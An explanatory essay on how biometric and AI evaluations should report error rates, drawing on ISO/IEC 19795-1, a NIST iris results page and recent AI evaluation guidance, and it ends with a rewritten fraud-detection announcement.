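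The current edition of ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), requires testers of search systems to report the false-positive identification rate (FPIR) and false-negative identification rate (FNIR) together, over the whole range of thresholds and ranks tested. They must also report the size of the database and the share of people the system failed to enrol or capture, or state that this share is unknown. Results from tests that search only for enrolled people are optional.

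The standard discourages single-number summaries such as the equal error rate and the area under the ROC curve. A tester who wants an overall figure must base it on how the system will operate, including how serious each kind of error is, and explain the calculation.

Other rules limit how testers can improve a result afterwards. The first step of an evaluation is to decide which aspects of performance to measure, and testers may discard samples only under criteria written down in advance. A test can't let people retry at increasingly loose thresholds until they are accepted, because nobody could then separate the effect of the extra attempts from the effect of the threshold.

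ISO/IEC do not specify which threshold matters most or which figure to put first in an announcement. They also require testers to estimate uncertainty but, oddly, allow them to leave the estimate out of the report.

### One algorithm on one page

NIST publishes a results page for each algorithm in its iris recognition test. A page updated in May 2026 gives these miss rates for searches among 500,000 people:

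| How NIST counts a miss | One eye | Both eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold for an FPIR of 0.01 | 1.2% | 0.51% |
| Below the threshold for an FPIR of 0.001 | 11.3% | 0.61% |
| Right person not first | 0.83% | 0.37% |
| Right person not in the top 100 | 0.59% | 0.26% |

In one-eye searches, the stricter threshold produces more than nine times as many misses. The miss rates at both thresholds have a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the increase. In more than one search in ten, the algorithm ranked the correct iris first but gave it a score too low to pass the stricter threshold.

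Scanning both irises instead of one cuts misses 2.2-fold at rank 1, 2.4-fold at an FPIR of 0.01 and about 19-fold at an FPIR of 0.001. (The one-eye database has a million entries, one for each iris, which may account for some of the difference.) The gain here is largest at the strict threshold, whereas in NIST's comparison of face search software from 2013 and 2018 it was smallest there. A reader who has only the rank-1 figure therefore can't tell whether the gain at a strict threshold is larger or smaller.

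The page is better than the leaderboard that leads to it. NIST's *IREX 10*, the main page of the iris test, orders developers by their miss rate at an FPIR of 0.01. It also has separate tables by rank, which it recommends for investigations. Someone who read only those tables would not see the 11.3%. Each table shows the developer's best entry by that table's metric, so one company may appear with different software in different tables.

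### What AI papers reported, and what guidance now asks for

AI research started from a much lower standard. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) examined results on 2,298 benchmark datasets from the website Papers with Code. For 77% of the datasets, the site listed only one metric. The most common metric was accuracy, which was used for 38% of the datasets, usually alone. Specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, appeared once. One score was listed under 63 variant names, and many results were labelled "AUC" without specifying which curve. The site's volunteers did not always copy every metric from a paper, so the papers themselves probably reported somewhat more metrics than the site listed.

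*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a rule on thresholds among recent guidance. It proposes a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, a developer should state which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether it chose those scores before the test. In one example, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks an expert's ability to solve laboratory problems.

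That cut-off applies to the model's total score, so it fixes what the result will mean for a safety decision but does not show how errors change as the model becomes more or less cautious. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for the number of questions and runs, a measure of uncertainty, and a list of the safeguards active during the test, because safeguards affect how often a model refuses. They grade only the reporting, so a thorough account of a poor test can get full marks.

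*Best Practice* (2026) is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to match the metric to the purpose, for example by using average accuracy for typical use and worst-case figures for risk. It also advises them to report uncertainty, keep full logs and document how they combine repeated attempts. It does not cover refusal tests or how to interpret results, and it lets evaluators choose the operating point.

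In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the team behind Rabanser and colleagues' study of agent reliability, quotes a recommendation to consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals. The team objects that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and that it omits models' confidence in their own answers. Readers need a confidence level for each answer to work out how many errors would remain at an operating point where the model declines its least certain ones.

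Work on error bars is more advanced. In a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimate both how hard each question is and how good each model is. NIST applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But error bars cannot correct a poorly chosen metric. The one-eye miss rate of 1.2% has a narrow margin of error, yet it would still badly mislead an agency that needs an FPIR of 0.001.

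### Start from a named use

The biometrics standard and the AI guidance suggest a set of rules that any developer could follow. The first is to name the use and derive the metric from it. This is mostly a matter of writing down what the errors cost. If *q* is the share of searches for people who are in the database, *m* the cost of a miss and *f* the cost of a false positive, the expected cost of a search is:

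*q* × FNIR × *m* + (1 − *q*) × FPIR × *f*

For the one-eye iris system, moving from an FPIR of 0.01 to 0.001 adds 10.1 percentage points of misses and removes 0.9 points of false positives. The strict setting is therefore cheaper only when:

*f*/*m* > 11.2 × *q*/(1 − *q*)

If half of the searches are for enrolled people, the strict setting is better only when a false positive does more than 11 times as much harm as a miss. An aid agency checking that new applicants have not registered before might find that one in 100 is already enrolled. For that agency, the strict setting is better when a false positive does more than about a ninth as much harm as a miss. The agency should look at the 11.3%, and a prison that checks mostly enrolled inmates should probably look at the 1.2%.

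People will disagree about how much worse one kind of error is than another. If a report states the ratio it assumes, readers can recalculate the result with their own, which they can't do from an accuracy figure alone.

### Fix the metric before the test

A developer who chooses the headline metric after seeing the results is more likely to report a gain that is due to chance. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, but each of five metrics has a 5% chance of showing a significant gain anyway. If the metrics were independent, the chance that at least one would show a gain is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Metrics computed from the same answers are correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but still more than 5%.

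Selective reporting is a bigger problem than luck. The seller of a two-eye scanner could truthfully advertise either a 2.2-fold or a 19-fold reduction in misses. The only way to stop the seller from searching for the larger figure is to choose what to report before the test, based on how the buyer will use the scanner. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which the developer registers its cut-off with an outside body before the test, which also gives readers a reason to believe the cut-off was chosen in advance.

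The same caution applies to prompts and other settings. The International Network tells evaluators to tune these on questions they leave out of the reported results, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

This rule can leave a tester with a metric that was fixed years ago and no longer suits the test, as may have happened with mugshot verification. The tester can then change the metric, as long as they report both metrics for the old and new systems.

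### Report two operating points

On the iris page, the one-eye and two-eye systems look fairly similar at an FPIR of 0.01 but entirely different at 0.001. A report should therefore give at least two operating points, one of them strict. If the system outputs scores, plotting the whole curve on logarithmic axes is even better.

Many AI systems have no threshold that a tester can adjust, but most have something similar. Testers can report a time horizon at both 50% and 80% success, score a question test with two different penalties for wrong answers, or give both an agent's average success rate and the share of tasks it completes on every attempt.

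### Put both error rates beside any multiple

A claim such as NIST's "20 times better" should come with the old and new error rates, in that case 4% and 0.2%. With both, a reader can calculate the change in percentage points, log-odds or nines, and see whether so few errors remain that wrong labels might explain them. This is the easiest rule to follow because it needs no new tests and only a few more words. The two rates are comparable only if both systems took the same test under the same conditions, so the report has to mention any difference.

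### State attempts, refusals and uncertainty

ISO/IEC require anyone reporting a verification system's false rejection rate to state how many attempts users get, and they count a failure to capture a usable image as a rejection. AI developers could similarly state how many tries a model had and what share of questions it declined. ISO/IEC also require reports to say when a figure is unknown. AI developers could do the same, because readers often assume a missing refusal rate is zero.

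The margin of error usually depends more on the number of separate people or questions than on the number of trials. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets half of the 1,000 answers right. If all 1,000 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the repeats add no information, and the margin for its accuracy on similar questions is about 10 points. A report should give both the number of people or questions and the number of trials, and calculate the margin from results grouped by question.

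### Publish results for each item

If a developer publishes the score and the correct label for every test item, readers can move the threshold, change the penalty or use another scale themselves. They can also compare systems more precisely. Suppose two models score 80% and 82% on the same 1,000 questions. Based on the totals alone, the difference has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so it could easily be luck. If the item-level results show that the models differ on only 40 questions, and the second model was right on 30 of those, the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points and the lead is unlikely to be luck.

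Published questions can end up in training data and spoil the test, and questions about weapons may be dangerous in themselves. A developer can avoid most of these problems by publishing each item's number, score and label while keeping its text private. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing sensitive details to an independent body, which then confirms them in the report. In biometrics, comparison scores are not personal data unless someone links them to identities. As a compromise, NIST lets readers of its iris page download the points behind each curve.

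### How large a strict test has to be

Strict operating points require many trials, because a test has to be large enough to contain some errors. The annex to the biometrics standard has two rules of thumb. The Rule of 3 is the bound for tests with no failures that the police example used. The Rule of 30 is that a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. For a false positive rate of one in a million, they give:

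| What the tester wants to show | False positives in the test | Independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than one in a million | 0 | 3 million |
| The rate, to within 30% | 30 | 30 million |
| The rate, to within 10% | 260 | 260 million |

The first row is harder to achieve than it looks. Even a system with a true false positive rate of one in 10 million has only a 74% chance of completing 3 million trials without a false positive.

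Independent comparisons of two faces would need two new people each time, or 6 million people for 3 million trials. Comparing everyone in a group of 2,450 with everyone else also gives 3 million pairs, but each face appears in 2,449 of them, so the result is less certain than it would be with 3 million independent trials. Getting enough trials is even harder for searches. NIST's 2018 face test ran 331,254 searches for people who weren't in the database, which by the Rule of 30 is enough to support an FPIR as low as about one in 11,000. Supporting one in a million would take about 90 times as many searches.

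False positives are easier to count for some AI systems. A company that monitors chatbot conversations may already have 30 million of them, and its staff can count the false positives by reading only the conversations that the detector flags. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 60% of those and raises 30 false alarms, staff need to read about 210 conversations. Measuring the miss rate is much harder, because the missed conversations are among the millions that nobody reads.

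When too few trials are available, evaluators should report the strictest threshold at which the test still produced about 30 errors, and give an upper bound on the error rate at any stricter threshold. A hospital with 5,000 normal scans could report a false positive rate of 0.6% (30 errors), but has too few scans to support a claim of one in 10,000.

### Readers, rivals and unknown uses

Most readers will remember one number from a report, whatever else it contains. The rules therefore require only that this number suit a stated use and that the second figure appear close enough that anyone quoting the first will see it. Some readers will still miss the second figure, as they would on NIST's iris leaderboard. Reporting a dozen error rates would probably work less well, because people would skip them all.

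Publishing several metrics also gives companies and journalists more figures to choose from. But a developer that publishes only one has often calculated several and chosen among them privately. Naming the headline metric in advance stops the developer from choosing it after seeing the results. A rival or a newspaper can still quote the most flattering or most alarming figure, but if several are published, anyone can check that figure against the others.

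General-purpose models are the hardest case because their developers can't list all the uses, let alone judge how serious each error would be. Researchers at Princeton University offer a partial answer: they separate work that a person reviews from work that runs unattended. A model that is right 90% of the time may be good enough for reviewed work but not for unattended work. A developer could report one figure for each, such as the average success rate for reviewed work and the share of tasks the model completes on every attempt for unattended work. Users with other needs would have to calculate their own figures from the item-level results, which will help only if the test resembles what they do.

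### One announcement, rewritten

An invented company sells software that looks for fraudulent invoices. Most customers let it block payments automatically. The company announces: "Our new version is 99% accurate and five times better at catching fraud." Both claims come from a test on 1,000 fraudulent and 50,000 genuine invoices:

| Setting | Genuine invoices flagged | Fraud missed, old version | Fraud missed, new version |
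|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, for automatic blocking | 0.1% | 45% | 30% |
| Loose, for review by staff | 2% | 20% | 4% |

The fivefold gain comes from the loose setting and the 99% from the strict one, where the old version was 99% accurate too. Software that never flagged anything would score 98%, because almost all of the invoices are genuine. Under the rules, the announcement might become:

> Our new version blocks 70% of fraudulent invoices, up from 55%, when it runs automatically. At that setting, it also blocks one genuine invoice in 1,000. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, about four in ten blocked invoices will be fraudulent. If your staff check each flagged invoice, you can use a looser setting that catches 96% of fraudulent invoices, up from 80%, and flags one genuine invoice in 50. We ran each version once on the same 51,000 invoices and counted fraudulent invoices that the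 software could not read as missed. The margin of error on each catch rate is at most about three percentage points. We chose these measures before the test, and our website lists the score for every invoice.

This is much longer than the original, and its first sentence reports a less impressive gain. A journalist with room for one line could still write that the software "blocks 70% of fraudulent invoices, up from 55%", which is what most of the company's customers would experience.
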